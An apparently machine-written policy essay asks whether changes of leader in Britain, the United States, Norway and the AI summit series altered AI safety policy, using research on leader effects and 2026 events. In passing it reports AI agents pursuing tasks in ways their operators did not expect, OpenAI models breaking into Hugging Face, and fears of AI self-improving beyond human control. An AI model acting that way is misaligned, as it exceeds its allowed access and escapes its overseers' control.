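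Norway did the most to continue the work. Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, reported in October that the government was preparing a new strategy for AI safety. In November Micaelsen announced that frontier safety would be Norway's main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). This suggests that the concern had spread beyond Støre to a ministry with its own plans, which makes it more likely to last.

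Three days later Micaelsen and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo. Under the statement, Britain's AI safety institute and its Norwegian counterpart are to share methods of testing advanced models. It creates no legal obligations. Its first two items are about computing infrastructure and the joint development of military AI, so Norway remains willing to use AI despite its alarm.

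Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reported that Stubb took part by video in the meeting that launched the Paris Call on 9 November. The Paris Call roughly separates the most active September signatories from the rest. Only five of the twenty countries on the September list were among its first six signatories, and the three that Government.nl listed as joining by the next day had all stayed out of the September call. Some of the other fifteen may never have been invited, and others may have signed since. But Germany, the largest economy on the September list, was absent in November, while Bahrain was there even though its leader had not signed in September.

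## What changed when leaders changed: Britain, the United States and the summit series

By the end of July 2026, Rishi Sunak, Joe Biden and Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, had all left office, and four countries had hosted the summits that began at Bletchley. If leaders' convictions drive AI policy, the policy should change when the leaders do. Researchers have tested the influence of leaders this way on other subjects, and their results suggest how much the method can show.

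### Deaths in office

Most changes of leader have causes, which makes it hard to tell what effect the new leader had. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* gives two examples from economics: coups are rarer when growth is good, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. When growth and the leader change together, the change in growth may therefore have caused the change of leader.

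Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got round this by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 usable cases since the Second World War and compared growth in the years before and after each death. Since a new leader may be better or worse than the old one, they looked for unusually large shifts in either direction, and found them. A leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) added roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After five years, that would leave a country nearly 8% richer than it would otherwise have been.

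Jones and Olken found that the effect was strong in autocracies but detected none in democracies. Most leaders active in AI diplomacy run democracies, which is a reason to expect their beliefs to matter less. But economic growth depends on millions of people's decisions, whereas a prime minister can invite foreign governments to a summit without asking parliament. The finding therefore probably applies better to AI laws than to AI summits.

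Even if leaders matter on average, it is hard to say which ones did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant, even with decades of data. There is less evidence for judging Sunak's effect on AI policy, since he was prime minister for twenty months and held one AI summit of his own.

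Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI than economic growth is. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) argue that former rebels are more likely to pursue a bomb as leaders, because people who have risked their lives for national independence tend to value it highly. A rebel past passes the timing test because it predates taking office. But rebels often come to power in insecure countries, which have their own reasons to want a bomb, and statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. In a later summary for policymakers, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) still advised officials to worry more about proliferation when a former rebel is in charge, though they called rebel experience only one factor among several.

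### Why elections are a weaker test

None of the leaders in AI diplomacy left office in a way that suits the Jones and Olken method. When Starmer replaced Sunak in July 2024, Britain also got a new governing party, hundreds of new MPs and different advisers. Within seven months, the United States had a new president and AI models had noticeably improved. Any of these could explain a change in British policy.

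Reverse causation is less of a worry here than in studies of growth, because AI played almost no part in the British or American elections of 2024, and Sunak did not lose office for holding a summit. But each election changed many other things at the same time, and nobody can separate the effect of the new leader's view of AI from the effects of those changes.

The change from Starmer to Andy Burnham in July 2026 is a better comparison, since Labour stayed in power. But it came within days of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which makes it hard to separate the effect of Burnham's personality on AI policy from the effect of the break-in.

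### What a substitute would have believed

Surveys of legislators give some idea of what another prime minister or president would have believed. In May 2023, the month Sunak first raised AI's dangers with company chiefs, YouGov polled 108 British MPs for Appraise, an AI policy network. Appraise's summary, *MP survey 2023* (2023), reports that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to handle it, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023).

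With 108 of 650 MPs answering, the margin of error on the 23% who felt they understood AI is about seven points, giving a range of roughly 16% to 30%. The published summary gives no figure for fear of extinction, but an MP who does not feel they understand AI is unlikely to firmly believe it could end humanity. A prime minister picked at random from that parliament would probably have started with no settled belief about that risk.

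The substitute might still have heeded the warnings, since Sunak too seems to have picked up his worry from them within weeks. A reasonable guess is that the substitute had perhaps a one-in-ten chance of making extreme risks the theme of a world summit. The survey supports a low estimate but isn't enough to determine how low.

Later evidence comes mostly from a campaign by ControlAI, a group that wants limits on superintelligence (AI that would far surpass people). The group briefs British legislators and asks them to sign statements. It had 16 signatories in February 2025, according to the technology news site BGR. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* later reported more than 100, led by Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. Eleven MPs from three parties also sponsored an amendment that would have recognised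 superintelligence as a possible threat to national security, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

The two houses have about 1,400 members, so 100 signatures come to roughly 7%. That is a poor estimate of the share who are worried, because some members never had a briefing and others may have signed to please a persistent visitor. More importantly, serving ministers do not usually sign letters asking their own government to change course, so the list leaves out the people most likely to become prime minister.

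*What Washington Says About AGI* reviews every member of the US Congress. Its pseudonymous author, zroe1, had one AI model research each member's public statements and another score them for concern about existential risk. The author calls the result subjective and noisy. The examples are more useful than the scores. Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer, also a Democrat, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning at 75. The review presents both men as exceptions.

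Specialists also disagree. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people who work on security and policy, found that 33% expected humans to lose control of AI within ten years, with no way to regain it. A new prime minister could easily get different answers depending on which specialists they asked.

By late 2026 a different leader in either country would have found it much harder to avoid the subject. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills to ban superintelligent AI were before both legislatures. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Nearly any British prime minister would now express concern about AI, but it is much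 less certain that this concern would extend to extinction, as Burnham's own ministers show.

### Britain under three prime ministers

| Prime minister | What the government said about the danger | Binding law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, to July 2024 | Extinction was unlikely but deserved global attention | Rejected for the time being |
| Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | His technology secretary called loss of control "catastrophic"; Starmer talked mainly about growth | Promised, then postponed |
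| Burnham, from July 2026 | AI was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" | None planned by early December 2026 |

The last column hardly changes, although the middle one changes a good deal. If leaders' personal alarm produced legislation, Burnham's government should have made the most progress on it.

Starmer had the best opportunity to pass a law, with a large majority and a manifesto promise to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. His ministers were expected to announce a bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans, but they withdrew it at the last minute without giving a reason, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. Yet his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was concerned about the danger. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs", and he had promised to compel the leading laboratories to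 release their safety data (both quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*).

In early 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to American criticism of European rules. Trump's return is a good explanation for that delay but can't explain the first one, which came four months before he won the election.

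Starmer's priorities are the most likely cause of both. *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* (Critch and Luke, 2025) describes a government that presented AI as a way to raise growth, make the state more efficient and reform public services. With those hopes, Starmer had little reason to hurry a law that the industry disliked, and he had a reason to wait once Trump was in office. He may also have shared Kyle's worry but given it lower priority. He said so little about extreme risks that his private view is unknown.

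Two events in February 2025 made it look as though Britain had abandoned Sunak's concern about AI risk. On 11 February, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, which about sixty countries signed, including China. Three days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

Britain and the United States gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The Americans objected to international regulation, while the British said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Taken at face value, the British complaint was that the declaration did too little about serious dangers, which Sunak might also have said. But a wish to stay close to Washington would have led to the same decision, and the government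 would have been unlikely to give that as its reason. The refusal alone is therefore almost useless as evidence of what Starmer believed.

The institute's new name was similarly ambiguous. "Security" sounded tougher and suited an American administration that had come to associate "safety" with censorship. But the institute had been testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking since Sunak founded it, and dropping bias from its work brought it, if anything, closer to the risks he had chosen for the Bletchley summit. The staff stayed and the companies kept cooperating. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

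### How Burnham became worried

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists Burnham's stated priorities as the cost of living, power for the regions and social care, and contrasts him with Starmer, who had often linked growth to AI. In his first week, Burnham scrapped Starmer's plan for digital identity and spread responsibility for technology across several departments, and nothing from that week suggests he was preoccupied with losing control of AI.

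On 7 September his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about the summer's incidents. Narayan (2026) explained in *Artificial intelligence update* that in each incident an AI agent had pursued a task in ways its operators did not expect. The government's own institute was among the organisations that reported such a case. The institute had also found in tests that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

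A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the Labour conference Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a new global code. Narayan was more sceptical, telling Fortune that people in the laboratories deserved to be taken seriously but that the "logical loops" needed to make AI an existential question were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

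Burnham made his strongest statement on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could do significant harm. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) connects the warning with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham was particularly concerned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wanted countries to agree on four principles at the G20: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. He also created a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

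Few leaders have said so openly what changed their position. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham attributed his intervention to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the laboratories and other leaders. The institute had written to him the day before, warning that AI's capabilities might outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham also told the MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the national cyber security agency in November than in the previous six months combined. He credited Sunak with establishing the institute, which he called "a global asset".

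Burnham's warning in 2026 can be traced back through the institute to Sunak's worry in 2023. This is about the best evidence there is that one leader's conviction had a lasting effect, since the institute informed a successor who had arrived with other priorities. But there were other influences on Burnham. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend, the attack on the department had already happened, and British voters were becoming more anxious, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found in September. Without the institute, he might have given much the same warning a little later and with less technical detail.

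The warning has not yet led to a law. At the Labour conference two months earlier, Narayan had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and had argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the work's owners but is not prohibited from developing a model. Earlier in September, Narayan (2026) had told the Commons business committee that he was still considering the full range of interventions. The committee's November report listed the missing measures, including legal powers to inspect models, compulsory incident reporting and the power to stop a dangerous system.

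On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest reason for having no law. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that no single country could pass one (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The fear is reasonable, since two of Anthropic's models became unavailable to everyone in June because of a letter from Washington. Burnham's government has put a substantial further £500 million into a package that covers testing and ordinary cyber defence, but his worry about AI has not led it to risk access to American AI. Sunak made the same choice when he let the companies refuse to hand over their models' weights.

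### The United States from Biden to Trump

The American change was faster. On 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, Donald Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the executive order on AI. By then all the order's deadlines had passed and agencies had written most of the reports, so the revocation mainly ended the requirement that developers tell the government about their most powerful models and share test results.

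Trump probably revoked Biden's order because he was following his party or opposing Biden, rather than because he dismissed AI risk. By the end of 2023 he had promised to cancel the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. During the same campaign he told interviewers that AI was dangerous. Another Republican running on that platform would very likely have revoked the order too.

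Whether President Biden's executive order on AI survived depended on who won the 2024 election. Kamala Harris, the other plausible winner, had led the White House's meeting with AI companies in May 2023 and had helped to promote the order, so she would have had little reason to repeal it. However, party explains the difference between the candidates at least as well as their private beliefs about AI.

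Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned European governments that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. The speech showed that Trump was not alone in his views, which weakens any explanation of the policy based on his temperament. Vance's conduct then changed with events, and by the summer of 2026 he was helping to study AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure.

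The government's testing body survived all this, which few would have predicted in January 2025. The Biden administration had created it in the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. A year later, when officials alarmed by Mythos needed a body that could test models, the centre was already available. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

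But the centre is struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety findings on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

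The claim in the same report that staff now answer informally to a White House office comes from two unnamed former officials. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a story in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury results that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are possible, and it will matter whether the centre publishes its results. If it gained influence but still published nothing, the president would know what the models can do and everyone else would have to trust him. One discouraging precedent is the voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finished in August but had still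 not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The British and American institutes both survived after the leaders who founded them left office, because their staff had rare skills that later governments found useful, even though those governments cared little about the founders' reasons. But the founders could not give the institutes lasting protection. No British law gives the institute a right to inspect models, and the American centre's public role shrank without anyone abolishing the centre.

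### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summit series changed leaders with each meeting because each had a new host. In May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea co-hosted the second summit with Sunak, and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. Seoul went further than Bletchley on extreme risks in some respects. Sixteen companies promised to set limits beyond which a model would be too dangerous to develop or release, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes. On the summit's second day, Sunak called the general election that ended his premiership.

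AI risk became a minor topic at the Paris summit in February 2025 because Emmanuel Macron's team had built the programme around investment and the public interest. In New Delhi in February 2026, Narendra Modi's government emphasised AI's uses in development and access to the technology. The summits' titles also reflect the change, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

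The focus on catastrophe faded at the first summit after Sunak left office, which fits the idea that it depended on him but fits other explanations equally well. France had agreed to host before he lost, and it would have had a national AI industry to promote regardless of who led Britain. If Sunak had stayed in office, he could have objected to the summit's agenda, but France would still have written it. India had no frontier AI company to restrain and hundreds of millions of people who might benefit from the technology.

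The summits continued because they were useful to hosts with different aims. A summit gives its host a week of attention and a room full of investors, which are as useful for promoting growth or development as for promoting safety. That flexibility also let later hosts move away from safety, the original subject, since no treaty or secretariat bound them to Bletchley's agenda.

Some of that agenda survived outside the summits' main sessions. The British institute continued to support the international scientific report on AI safety. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the institute brought together more than 100 experts for the report, along with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. Governments were free to set the report aside, and largely did in Paris, but the experts continued to assess the risks that the summits had stopped discussing.

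In the autumn of 2026 leaders took up loss of control again, mostly outside the summit series, at the UN Security Council and in the September call and the Paris Call. Macron, who had presided over the summit that did most to push the subject aside, was behind two of those three. His example is a useful check on the British and American ones because the priority changed under the same leader. Burnham now wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The United States is a G20 member, and according to Ahmed, the White House has reportedly told members to avoid new global rules.
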